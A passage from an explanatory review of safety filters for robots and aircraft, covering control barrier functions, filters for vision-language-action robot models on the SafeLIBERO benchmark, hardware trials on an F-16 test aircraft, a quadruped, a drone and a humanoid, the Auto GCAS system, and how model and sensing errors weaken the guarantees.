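Politowicz and colleagues also tested a precomputed safety shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues. In FlappyBird, it prevented every unsafe action, but the agent never learned to play. They suspect that the agent relied on the shield instead of learning what its own actions did. Their comparison can't isolate the benefit of removing useless actions, though, because the two shields also handled rewards differently. The precomputed shield credited the reward to the action the agent proposed, while their new shield credited it to the action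 the agent carried out.

Removing useless actions doesn't reduce performance if at least one best action remains in every state. Hand-written rules don't guarantee this, and may remove actions that aren't useless. For example, the driving agent received the same reward anywhere on the road, so an optimal policy could steer right through a right-hand bend while already on the right, but the rule forbids this. The restriction is harmless if another equally good route remains, but someone has to check this for each task.

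The hand-written rules also give a weaker safety guarantee than a safe set because they classify individual actions. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed action may still make a later failure unavoidable, for example if a car has too much momentum to turn in time. A safety rule that removes too few actions may let the robot crash, whereas a relevance rule that removes too few only slows learning. If a relevance rule removes too many, the agent may be unable to do the task.

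### Where the model and the reward come from

The filters in these experiments have unusually accurate models of their environments. Safety Gymnasium supplies no equations for the car's motion, so the rollout filter predicts it with the same simulator in which the car drives, and the predicted and actual stops follow the same physics. In the quadrotor benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues drew the disturbances from the same bounded set they had used to compute the safe set. A run without violations shows that the method and the code work as intended under these conditions, but not how often a physical quadrotor would meet a gust outside the assumed bounds.

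Even in simulation, a filter can fail if its designers describe the danger incompletely. In CartPole, Politowicz and colleagues tested a model-based shield that checked the pole's angle, although an episode also ended if the cart moved too far to the side. The shield allowed actions that it classified as safe but that led to failure.

Researchers also take the reward as given in these experiments. They write it before training and use it to measure success, so a car in the Goal task that drove safely to a wrongly marked target would still receive a full score.

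## Simulation experiments with robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs motion commands for a robot arm. It learns mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain no obstacles, the model has no examples of avoiding them.

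A safety filter can correct a model's commands without retraining the model. But in the experiments described so far, the designers specified in advance which objects were obstacles. A robot that follows instructions can't rely on such a list, because the bowl it has to pick up now may be an obstacle during the next task. Its filter has to infer what the arm must avoid from the images and the instruction.

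### From a camera image to a barrier function

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, attach a control barrier filter called AEGIS to a VLA model. Before the arm moves, the system finds the obstacle in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, receives the instruction and a picture of the scene. It names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
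2. An object detector draws a box around that object in the picture.
3. Depth cameras measure how far away each point in the box is, which gives a cloud of points in space. The system discards the fifth of the points farthest from the centre as probable errors and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The system fits the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains the remaining points.

A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. A quadratic program runs 20 times a second and picks the permitted command nearest to the VLA model's. Each run takes about 0.36 milliseconds, roughly 1/47 of the time the VLA model needs.

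The filter leaves the arm a lot of freedom. The barrier gain is 10 per second, and in the filter's model a command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 metres per second. The barrier therefore restricts movement at that speed only when the gripper is within 2 centimetres of the obstacle's ellipsoid.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The obstacle's ellipsoid may not fully enclose it, however, because the third step may discard points that belong to the obstacle. The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the arm or any second obstacle.

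### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The arm rarely hits anything in the original tasks, so they chose 16 tasks and added everyday objects as obstacles. At Level I the obstacle is near the object the arm has to pick up, and at Level II it is in the arm's path. This gives 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each, or 1,600 episodes. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the arm can knock over an obstacle such as a milk carton and still complete the task.

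The policy was a version of Physical Intelligence's VLA model π0.5 trained on LIBERO. Adding the AEGIS filter reduced collisions from 82.9% to 31.1% of episodes and raised task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors in identifying, locating or measuring the obstacle, and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect.

On average, 68.9% of episodes were collision-free and the robot completed the task in 67.5%, so the share in which it completed the task without a collision could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%. Three later studies count these episodes directly.

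### Three later filters

AEGIS locates its obstacle only once, so the barrier is in the wrong place if the obstacle moves. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, instead identify the object the arm is reaching for and treat everything else as an obstacle. They find this object using the VLA model's *attention heads*, components that weight different parts of the image. Using four trial episodes, they found a head whose weights concentrate on the object the arm is about to pick up or the place where it will put it down. For each object, the filter adds up these weights over recent steps and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher merely because of their size. If no object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

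This head identifies the object the policy is approaching, which may not be the one the user asked for. If the policy reaches for the wrong bowl, the filter exempts that bowl.

Park and colleagues also track every object at each step. They added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They ran 200 episodes for each combination of LIBERO suite and level. The suites are groups of tasks that vary the layout (Spatial), the object (Object) or the instruction (Goal), or that require several steps (Long).

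The filter in Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), *VLPSA*, protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It divides the space around the arm into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation in the free space. In one dimension, this means finding a function with a given negative second derivative that is zero at the obstacles. Between two walls 1 metre apart, with a second derivative of −2, the solution is

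h(x) = x(1 − x),

where x is the distance from one wall. It is zero at both walls and 0.25 in the middle. In three dimensions, the solution is likewise zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in between, so it can serve as a barrier function for obstacles of any shape.

The filter applies the barrier inequality to many points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between those points. When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds points for it too.

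*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) keeps most of AEGIS but protects the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. The filter also tracks small patches of the camera image from frame to frame and moves the obstacle's ellipsoid with them. The study includes 1,600 standard episodes and six conditions of 624 episodes each, in which the obstacle stands still, circles, moves back and forth, or slides 50, 150 or 300 millimetres away.

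All four studies used π0.5. The table's last column and the averages for Park and colleagues come from simple arithmetic on the published results.

| Study | Filter | No collision | Task completed | Both | No collision, task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | None | 17.1% | 57.8% | Not given | Not given |
| | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Park and colleagues, static | None | 17.7% | 56.4% | 15.8% | 1.9% |
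| | Attention-guided | 72.6% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 15.8% |
| Park and colleagues, moving | None | 23.8% | 69.4% | 21.4% | 2.4% |
| | Attention-guided | 73.1% | 69.1% | 55.8% | 17.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| | VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% | 39.1% |
| Agarwal, static | None | 16.6% | 60.0% | 15.1% | 1.5% |
| | Multi-link | 73.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% | 21.3% |
| Agarwal, six conditions | None | 34.4% | 62.9% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
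| | Multi-link | 72.7% | 61.4% | 50.4% | 22.3% |

Only rows from the same study and setting are comparable. Wilkinson and colleagues changed the success criteria, ran the controllers faster and ignored contacts in which the visible shapes didn't overlap and the obstacle didn't move. Agarwal counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than a millimetre from where it should be. Counting only episodes with recorded contact between robot and obstacle lowers the filtered collision rate in the six conditions from 27.3% to 13.2%.

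### Collision-free episodes that fail

Every filter prevented most of the collisions, but the robot still failed to complete the task in many collision-free episodes. Unfiltered π0.5 had few collision-free failures, partly because it seldom avoided a collision. With VLPSA, 39.1% of all episodes were collision-free failures. In the Object suite, the arm avoided collisions in 94.2% of episodes but completed the task without a collision in only 38.2%, so more than half of the episodes were collision-free failures.

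Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own protocol, which allows a direct comparison. AEGIS had collisions in 27.0% of episodes and VLPSA in 8.8%, about two thirds fewer. But VLPSA did not complete more tasks safely. The share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free was 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for VLPSA, a difference within the statistical uncertainty.

Several things can go wrong after the filter corrects a command. The VLA model may command the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevents it from touching. When the arm is already holding an object, it may need to take a long detour while the model keeps directing it along the short, blocked route, like the earlier robot at the wall. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to heights that rarely occur in the training data, where the model behaves erratically. In Agarwal's system,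 the model outputs ten commands at a time and can't respond to a correction until the next batch.

One possible remedy is to apply the constraint while the model is still generating its commands. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does this and reports that 82.81% of SafeLIBERO episodes were collision-free and 81.62% were successful. Both rates were higher than those for the unguided model and for a filter that corrects individual commands. The two rates imply that at least 64% of episodes were both collision-free and successful, but the paper's conclusion doesn't give the exact share.

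#### Why fewer collisions can mean more successes

A perfect filter can't improve a policy that is already safe, as an earlier section explained. But without a filter, π0.5 is far from safe on SafeLIBERO, and some of its failures result from collisions. The arm may get stuck on an obstacle, or knock it over and hide the object needed for the task. A filter can turn such episodes into successes.

Filtering can also lower the success rate. In Agarwal's static test, the unfiltered arm collided and failed in 38.5% of episodes, but in 44.9% it collided and still completed the task. A filter can make episodes of the first kind succeed and those of the second kind fail, for example when the arm would have reached its target by pushing the obstacle aside. The two effects almost cancelled out in this test. Collisions fell from 83.4% to 27.0%, while the success rate rose only from 60.0% to 60.3%. With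 AEGIS, success rose in three of the four suites but fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the Long suite.

#### Learning to avoid collisions without a filter

Safe failures also occur when the VLA model itself has learned to avoid obstacles. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and tested them without a filter. Any safety violation ended the episode and counted as a failure. In the easiest tests with obstacles on a table, π0.5 collided in only 2.7% of episodes but completed the task in 58.0%. It failed without a collision in the remaining 39% or so.

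In some of the failed episodes, the arm stopped or moved back and forth until time ran out, or got into a position where it could hardly move. In others, it picked up the wrong object when several looked alike. These grasps were stable and collision-free, so a collision filter would not have corrected them.

### Constraints that geometry does not supply

A robot arm can carry a cup of water over a laptop without touching it, so a collision filter permits the movement even though the water might spill. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to find such dangers. It receives a list of the objects in the scene and the name of the object in the gripper. It then answers which positions the arm should avoid, where it should be cautious, and whether it may tilt what it is holding. Each answer changes a different part of the quadratic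 program:

- To keep the cup from passing above the laptop, the system extends the laptop's point cloud upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a rounded shape around it. The barrier function keeps the gripper outside this shape, which consists mostly of air.
- To make the arm more cautious, the system flattens the function α in the barrier inequality. In one test it changed from h² to h²/4, so the arm could approach the boundary at only a quarter of the previous speed.
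- To keep the cup upright, the system adds a penalty for rotation. This is not a hard constraint, because a strict limit could leave the program without a solution. The filter can therefore still tilt the cup, and the safety guarantee doesn't cover spills caused by tilting.

Brunke and colleagues tested the language model, GPT-4o, on more than 50 constraints they had specified themselves. When they asked about one constraint at a time, the model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. At these rates, a scene with 50 real constraints would also get about 33 unnecessary ones. Adding an unnecessary constraint is safer than missing a real one, but it may block a movement the task requires. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the model found only 78%, and just 29% of its proposals were correct.

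Another test used a real arm that people steered by remote control. With an ordinary collision filter, the arm violated the constraints in 65% of time steps while carrying a cup of water near some books. The semantic filter prevented every violation in this and all the other test cases. However, the system had generated the constraints, so this result can't reveal dangers that the language model missed.

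*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) seeks more general rules. It uses generative models to turn examples of undesirable situations into a written "constitution" for robots, which it then amends automatically. The amendments can improve agreement with the desired answers on ASIMOV, the paper's new benchmark of safety questions. But a written rule doesn't limit a motor command until someone translates it into a condition on states or actions. Brunke and colleagues have such translations for 12 spatial relations, including "above", "under" and "around".

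### Filters that take the constraint as text

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai tried to avoid writing a separate translation for each constraint by training a Hamilton-Jacobi value function that takes the constraint as an additional input. The same scene can then have a high value under "avoid the milk box" and a low one under "avoid the wine bottle". If the value of a proposed action is too low, the filter looks for a similar action with a high enough value.

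One version of the filter receives the true positions of all objects from the simulator. The other receives camera images, the robot's joint readings and the written constraint, all processed by part of π0.5. The commands come from simple controllers that ignore the constraint, so these experiments test the filter but not a complete VLA robot. The table shows the results for 50 scenes per task.

| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with true state | Filter with images |
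|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions / success | 76% / 100% | 46% / 60% | 46% / 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions / dirt removed | 84% / 62% | 48% / 9% | 72% / 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order / finished stack | 0% / 0% | 82% / 48% | 80% / 52% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order / finished stack | 0% / 0% | 94% / 14% | 64% / 0% |

In the first two tasks, the robot had to avoid one or two of three objects. Collisions remained frequent even when the filter received the true state. The robot did worst when wiping with images, removing hardly any dirt and still colliding in 72% of scenes. With the true state, using a separate filter for each object reduced collisions during wiping to 18%. Much of the difficulty in wiping therefore seems to come from handling every constraint with a single network.

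The filter did respond to the text. In a separate test of the image version with the block-moving task, the controller steered the arm towards one of two objects. The arm touched the object that the constraint prohibited in 26% of scenes, and a permitted object in 74%. With objects that hadn't appeared in the filter's training, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the constraint made little difference.

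#### Order as a safety constraint

In the stacking tasks, the constraint names the next block, for example "grasp the red cube". The controller always reaches for the nearest block, which was never the named one at the start. A state counts as a failure if the gripper is more than a set distance from the named block, so the filter guides the gripper toward it.

This resembles the reach-avoid sets described earlier because part of the task is now in the filter. That also explains how a safety filter could raise the share of finished three-block stacks from zero to about half. The filter still doesn't specify how to build a stack. Many attempts failed after the gripper had reached the right block, some because the arm hit blocks it had already stacked.

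### What the system must recognise

These systems can turn an instruction into a formal constraint if the instruction describes a region to avoid and the system recognises the relevant objects. "Don't carry water over the laptop" works because "over the laptop" specifies a definite region. "Bring me the bowl next to the cookie box" describes a result, so the VLA model still has to pick the right bowl. A filter with a text input can accept a wider range of instructions, but Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't guarantee that the robot follows them.

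Even for a region to avoid, the guarantee depends on the filter's estimate of the obstacle's position. Agarwal measured this with an obstacle that slides 300 millimetres away. The unfiltered arm collided in 46.0% of episodes. A filter that kept using the obstacle's initial position reduced this to 30.3%, and tracking the obstacle reduced it to 22.4%. When the filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and motion, the rate was still 18.4%, so better perception would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. Other likely causes are that the filter only approximates how the arm moves, doesn't protect the upper arm and doesn't account for the obstacle's speed. It also passes the original command through when no permitted action exists.

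The system also has to identify the right obstacle. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and Agarwal's filter applied its constraint to a different object. The arm can satisfy that constraint throughout the episode and still hit the real obstacle.

Recognising a violation is harder still. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 250 observations in which the robot had violated a written constraint and 250 in which it hadn't. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95% of the safe observations but only 56% of the violations. Two models classified all 500 observations as safe. If such a model defined the failure set, the filter would treat many failures as acceptable states, and even calculating the safe set perfectly wouldn't correct this. Tabbara and colleagues therefore used the simulator's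 true positions to define failures, even when training the version that works from images.

Some instructions are themselves dangerous, and a robot has to recognise this before it starts to move. Cui and colleagues tested two models that reason about robot tasks but don't control the arm. The models refused 80% and 56% of openly malicious instructions, but only 20% and 36% of those with a hidden danger.

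An instruction can also fail to match the scene. Tabbara and colleagues gave their filter an instruction to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the only object of that colour was a cylinder. The robot still grasped the blocks in the intended order in 64% of scenes. They count this as correct, but a user who wanted a cube might have preferred the robot to stop.

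## Hardware trials and systems in service

In most of the simulations so far, the filter predicted the robot's motion with the same physics model that the simulator used to move it. Real motors respond late, and sensors and maps contain errors, so engineers also have to test filters on hardware. They can rarely do many runs, and many trials record only whether the robot stayed within its limits, not whether it finished its task.

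### Barrier functions on a fighter jet

In September 2024, a pilot at Edwards Air Force Base repeatedly tried to fly the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software, past limits that a safety filter was enforcing. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 test points over five flights. They believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

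The filter, called Guardrails, can also supervise an AI pilot, but in these tests a human proposed every action. Each action was a roll rate and a load factor, which is the force the pilot feels, in multiples of gravity (g). Guardrails derives its barrier function h from a simulated backup manoeuvre, as described earlier. In these tests the manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

Finding the nearest permitted action would require the gradient of h, which is expensive to compute for a simulated trajectory with eight state variables. Guardrails instead mixes two commands:

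u = (1 − λ) · (pilot's command) + λ · (backup command), with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

The engineer chooses the constant β. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup turn takes over completely. Far inside the set, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies the aircraft.

This method needs little computation, but λ depends only on the aircraft's state and not on what the pilot commands. Suppose λ is 0.5 near the altitude floor, the pilot asks for 3 g to climb away, and the backup command is 1 g. The filter then commands 2 g, although the pilot's 3 g would have taken the aircraft away from the floor faster. The filter's influence also fades slowly with distance from the edge, falling to 50% at h = 0.69/β and to 10% only at h = 2.3/β. This slow fade may partly explain why Guardrails activated well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, which Singletary and colleagues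 list as a weakness.

The table shows the main kinds of test. A geofence is a virtual wall at the edge of the permitted airspace.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | Measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Aircraft stayed within both limits |
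| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then kept rolling towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed inside |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Descended towards both at once | Aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up in time |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits several times in 10 minutes | Fence and floor held, with slight load overshoots |

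The overshoots came from a simplification in the filter's model, in which the load on the aircraft approaches the commanded value without passing it. The engineers therefore capped only the command, but the real aircraft briefly exceeded the commanded value. Capping the command slightly below 4 g could have kept the load within the limit.

Singletary and colleagues plot λ, the strength of the intervention, for each test. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and it fell quickly to zero when the pilot turned away from the ceiling. In the geofence test, it stayed close to 1 while the pilot rolled towards the fence. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, λ rose and fell repeatedly and the aircraft bobbed. A more aggressive blend would have reduced the bobbing, but the team considered it more important to leave the pilot some control near the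 limits.

The engineers tuned the backup turn using pilots' comments on how it felt, but they report no pilot ratings of the filter. The tests also couldn't show whether Guardrails interferes with a legitimate mission, because the pilot's job was to break the limits. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

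After 14 successes in 14 tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the tests were a random sample of the situations the filter will face, but the team chose them. Deliberate attacks on the limits are in one respect a harder test than ordinary flying, but they cover only the kinds of attack that someone planned.

### A four-legged robot at a gap

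The clearest comparison between staying safe and completing a task comes from *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in which a four-legged Unitree Go2 had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. The task policy only commanded the robot to walk towards the far side, so whether it crossed depended on how the filter changed those commands.

They compared three filters, all based on learned value functions:

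- The *avoid-only* filter preserves the robot's ability to avoid failures, such as tipping over or hitting the ground with its body.
- The *reach-avoid* filter preserves its ability to get to the far side without a failure, but places no requirement on what happens afterwards.
- The *strict reach-avoid-stay* filter also preserves its ability to remain safely on the far side from the moment it arrives.

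The calculation for the third filter works outwards from the target set, like the earlier reach-avoid-stay calculation. But on its way, the robot must not enter target states in which it can't remain safe, such as being in mid-air at an angle that makes a fall inevitable.

Each filter then ran in 1,000 simulated episodes, in which an adversary pushed the robot's body with a force of up to 30 newtons. An episode counts as "safe" if the robot avoided failure throughout, "crossed" if it reached the far side in any condition, and "succeeded" if it crossed, landed safely and remained safe until the end.

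| Filter, in simulation | Safe | Crossed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

With the avoid-only filter, the robot stayed safe but failed its task in 849 of the 1,000 episodes. This filter's safe rate was almost as high as the best filter's, and the difference is not statistically significant. In the failed attempt that Oh and colleagues illustrate, the robot's hind legs never left the starting side.

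The reach-avoid filter had the opposite problem. The robot crossed in 874 episodes but succeeded in only 633. In the other 241, it failed after crossing, either on landing or while trying to steady itself. With the strict filter, every safe episode was also a success. The remaining 131 episodes with that filter ended in a safety failure, so even the best filter was far from guaranteeing safety under these pushes. But including the task in the filter did not make the robot less safe.

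Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact value functions, the strict filter keeps success possible from almost every state where it was possible without the filter. They don't prove that the robot will eventually cross, because the filter, like the earlier grid robot's, also permits waiting forever. In the experiment, the walking policy kept commanding the robot to move forwards, and the permitted commands closest to the policy's made it build up speed, crouch and jump.

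Oh and colleagues ran only the strict filter on a real robot, a Go2. The robot crossed the gap, landed and stayed upright, which shows that a filter learned in simulation can produce the jump on physical hardware. They don't say how many attempts it took. The table's comparison of the three filters comes entirely from simulation.

The same pattern appeared in simulated races between small model cars, with 1,000 races per filter. With the avoid-only filter, the car avoided collisions in 98.2% of races but overtook only one opponent per race on average, then stayed stuck behind the next. With the strict filter, it avoided collisions in 98.0% of races and overtook an average of 9.6 opponents.

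### A drone at the edge of its map

A drone exploring a building has to approach places it hasn't seen, which is also where it might hit something that isn't on its map. Paudel, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots*, use two barrier functions for this. One keeps the drone 35 centimetres from mapped obstacles, and the other keeps it 35 centimetres from unmapped space. Both have the form

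h = tanh(2(distance − 0.35)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is zero at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With only two constraints, the filter can compute the nearest permitted velocity from a formula, which suits the drone's small onboard computer.

The gain for the second barrier varies between 0.2 and 1 and is lowest where much of the nearby space is unmapped. Inside the safe set, a lower gain makes the barrier inequality stricter. At 60 centimetres from unmapped space, the drone can approach at its full speed of 20 centimetres per second with a gain of 1, but at only about 6 centimetres per second with a gain of 0.2. Paudel and colleagues nevertheless describe the low gain as a relaxation that lets the drone approach unexplored areas.

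The hardware trial consisted of three flights of up to 120 seconds in a fairly open hall with some obstacles. A planner and a simple steering controller proposed the velocities, and the filter changed them in 6.7%, 14.4% and 14.7% of control cycles. In the third flight, the boundary with unmapped space caused 172 of the 176 interventions.

The drone never touched an obstacle, but this was not entirely due to the filter, because a human operator could end a flight when the drone came too close to something. At its closest, the drone's centre was 25 centimetres from an obstacle, well inside the 35-centimetre margin. The drone has a radius of 22 centimetres, so it was about 3 centimetres from contact.

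The drone violated the limit on approaching unmapped space in every flight. The lowest barrier values, converted to distances, put the drone about 12 centimetres from unmapped space in the first flight, 74 centimetres inside it in the second and 10 centimetres inside it in the third. Errors in the mapping software can also shift the boundary, so the drone may not have flown into places it had never seen. Either way, it was in a state that the filter should have excluded.

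Paudel and colleagues compare the explored area with and without the filter only in simulation, where the drone explored 82 square metres in 120 seconds with the filter and 56 without it. They attribute the difference to the filter moderating the steering controller's excessive avoidance of obstacles. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a filter that leaves safe commands unchanged. They also report no spread over repeated runs. The hardware flights had no unfiltered comparison, so they can't show whether the filter helped or hindered exploration.

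### A humanoid that may touch only one switch

Some tasks require a robot to touch one object without touching another right next to it. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested such a task with a Unitree G1 humanoid in front of two wall-mounted safety switches. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms and worked the switches with a rigid tool on its right wrist. The switches carried no current.

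Before each series of trials, the system uses the robot's head camera to build a simple model of the scene, with boxes around the switches and nearby wall surfaces. When the operator selects a target switch, the system removes that switch's box from the constraints. A barrier filter then keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from everything else. If the operator keeps pushing towards a forbidden object at that distance, the arm returns to its starting pose and stays there until the operator restarts it.

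In each of six rounds at each of two standing positions, the operator first tried to work the target switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The robot completed 10 of the 12 target operations and never touched the wrong switch. Both failures occurred when the operator changed the target for the last round at each position, because the tool couldn't reach the new target properly from there. The robot was safe in both rounds but didn't do what the operator wanted, which readers can see only because Liu and colleagues counted completed operations separately.

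The standing position also affected how often the filter intervened. The filter changed 8.5% of commands at the first position, where the tool started 28 centimetres from the forbidden box, and 26.8% at the second, where the robot stood closer to the wall and the tool started 12 centimetres from the box. At another position, the starting pose was less than 5 centimetres from the box, so returning to it no longer took the arm to safety. Moving the robot back by about 19 centimetres solved this but put one of the switches out of reach.

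One round produced a deadlock that lasted 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the forbidden box to a position where the software could no longer calculate a valid direction away from the box, so the software held the arm still. Because the arm didn't move, the next calculation failed for the same reason, and so did about 3,000 more, until the operator ordered the arm to retreat. Most of the 158 holds were harmless, with 148 lasting no more than two control cycles, but the software had no time limit on holds and no automatic way out of a deadlock.

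The hardware trial had no unfiltered runs, so it doesn't show how often the operator would have hit the wrong switch without the filter. Liu and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, on a different task in which a robot finger presses a button. There, 5 of 9 unfiltered runs succeeded without forbidden contact. With a filter that allowed the whole hand to touch the target, 6 did, and in the other three another finger pressed against the guard around the button. When the filter allowed only the index fingertip to touch the button, all 9 succeeded. The filter on the real robot used the coarser rule, which exempts the whole target switch from the ban on contact.

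If the operator selects the wrong switch, the filter leaves that one within reach and protects the other.

### Ground collision avoidance in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which recovered the unconscious student's F-16 described earlier, has been in service since 2014. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components in March 2026. Its years of use by pilots who were not testing it provide a kind of evidence that short trials can't.

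According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's developers ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering with the pilot as their second, and preventing collisions as their third. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. If a component that the system depends on fails, the system must not start a recovery, because a faulty sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

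To make "do not interfere" measurable, the developers needed to know when an automatic recovery would annoy a pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. They then rated its timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The developers used these results to define an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

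This leaves little room for error. In the May 2016 incident, the F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds, an average of more than 1,350 feet every 1.5 seconds. But recovering earlier can also reduce safety. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

The official counts of rescues differ slightly, presumably because they date from different times. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL) *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The system has spread to other fighters, including the F-35 in 2019. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter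 jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the rescue of an F-22. The software took over while the jet was upside down and finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.

These results are stronger evidence than a trial can offer, because nobody staged the dangers. Counting a rescue still requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science reports two other cases in which the pilots lost consciousness but came round during the automatic pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving both pilots, which is plausible, since they might not have woken in time without it.

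AFRL also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities result from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure describes the system's capability, and confirming it would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as a count of rescues. The count of rescues also leaves out recoveries that interrupted a low pass the pilot had under control. However, the system is required to record data on every activation, including these.

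## When the guarantee fails: model error, settings and stress tests

A robot with a safety filter can stay inside the safe set and still not do what its user wants, like the delivery robot that never leaves its charging station. It can also leave the safe set while the filter is running, as the exploring drone did when it came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle despite a limit of 35. When a robot leaves the set, one of the assumptions of the theorem behind the filter didn't hold. The robot may have moved differently from its model, measured its position wrongly, acted too late or had no permitted action left.

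### How errors enter the barrier inequality

Suppose a robot that sets its own velocity approaches an obstacle at speed w from distance d. The filter enforces w ≤ αd, and errors can affect either side.

An error in the dynamics model can make the robot's actual speed differ from the speed the filter limits. The filter limits only w, so if a gust adds up to 0.2 metres per second, the robot approaches at up to w + 0.2. Sensing errors affect the distance the filter uses to set that limit. If the sensor overestimates d by 10 centimetres and the gain is 1 per second, the filter permits an extra 0.1 metres per second.

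A digital controller holds each command until the next update. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the barrier inequality only at the updates is not sufficient for safety. Old measurements make this worse. In the earlier example with an update every tenth of a second, a gain of 10 was just low enough to prevent a collision. Suppose instead that the robot adjusts its speed continuously, but its measurements are always a tenth of a second old. If it starts at rest 10 centimetres from the obstacle and always moves at the maximum permitted speed, it reaches the obstacle after a tenth of a second. The measured distance is not yet zero, so the filter still permits the robot to move, and it goes another 5 centimetres.

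### A somewhat larger set

The barrier inequality limits the damage if the errors are bounded. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, show that a sufficiently small disturbance may push the system out of the safe set, but a somewhat larger set stays invariant. If the disturbance can lower h at a rate of at most δ, the filter still ensures that

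ḣ ≥ −αh − δ.

Once h falls to −δ/α, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so h can't fall further. With gusts of 0.2 metres per second and a gain of 1, the robot may end up 20 centimetres outside the safe set. A gain of 5 reduces this to 4 centimetres. The robot could still hit the obstacle unless the designers place the edge of the safe set at least that far from it. The filter must also be able to enforce the inequality wherever h is at least −δ/α, which includes this strip outside the safe set.

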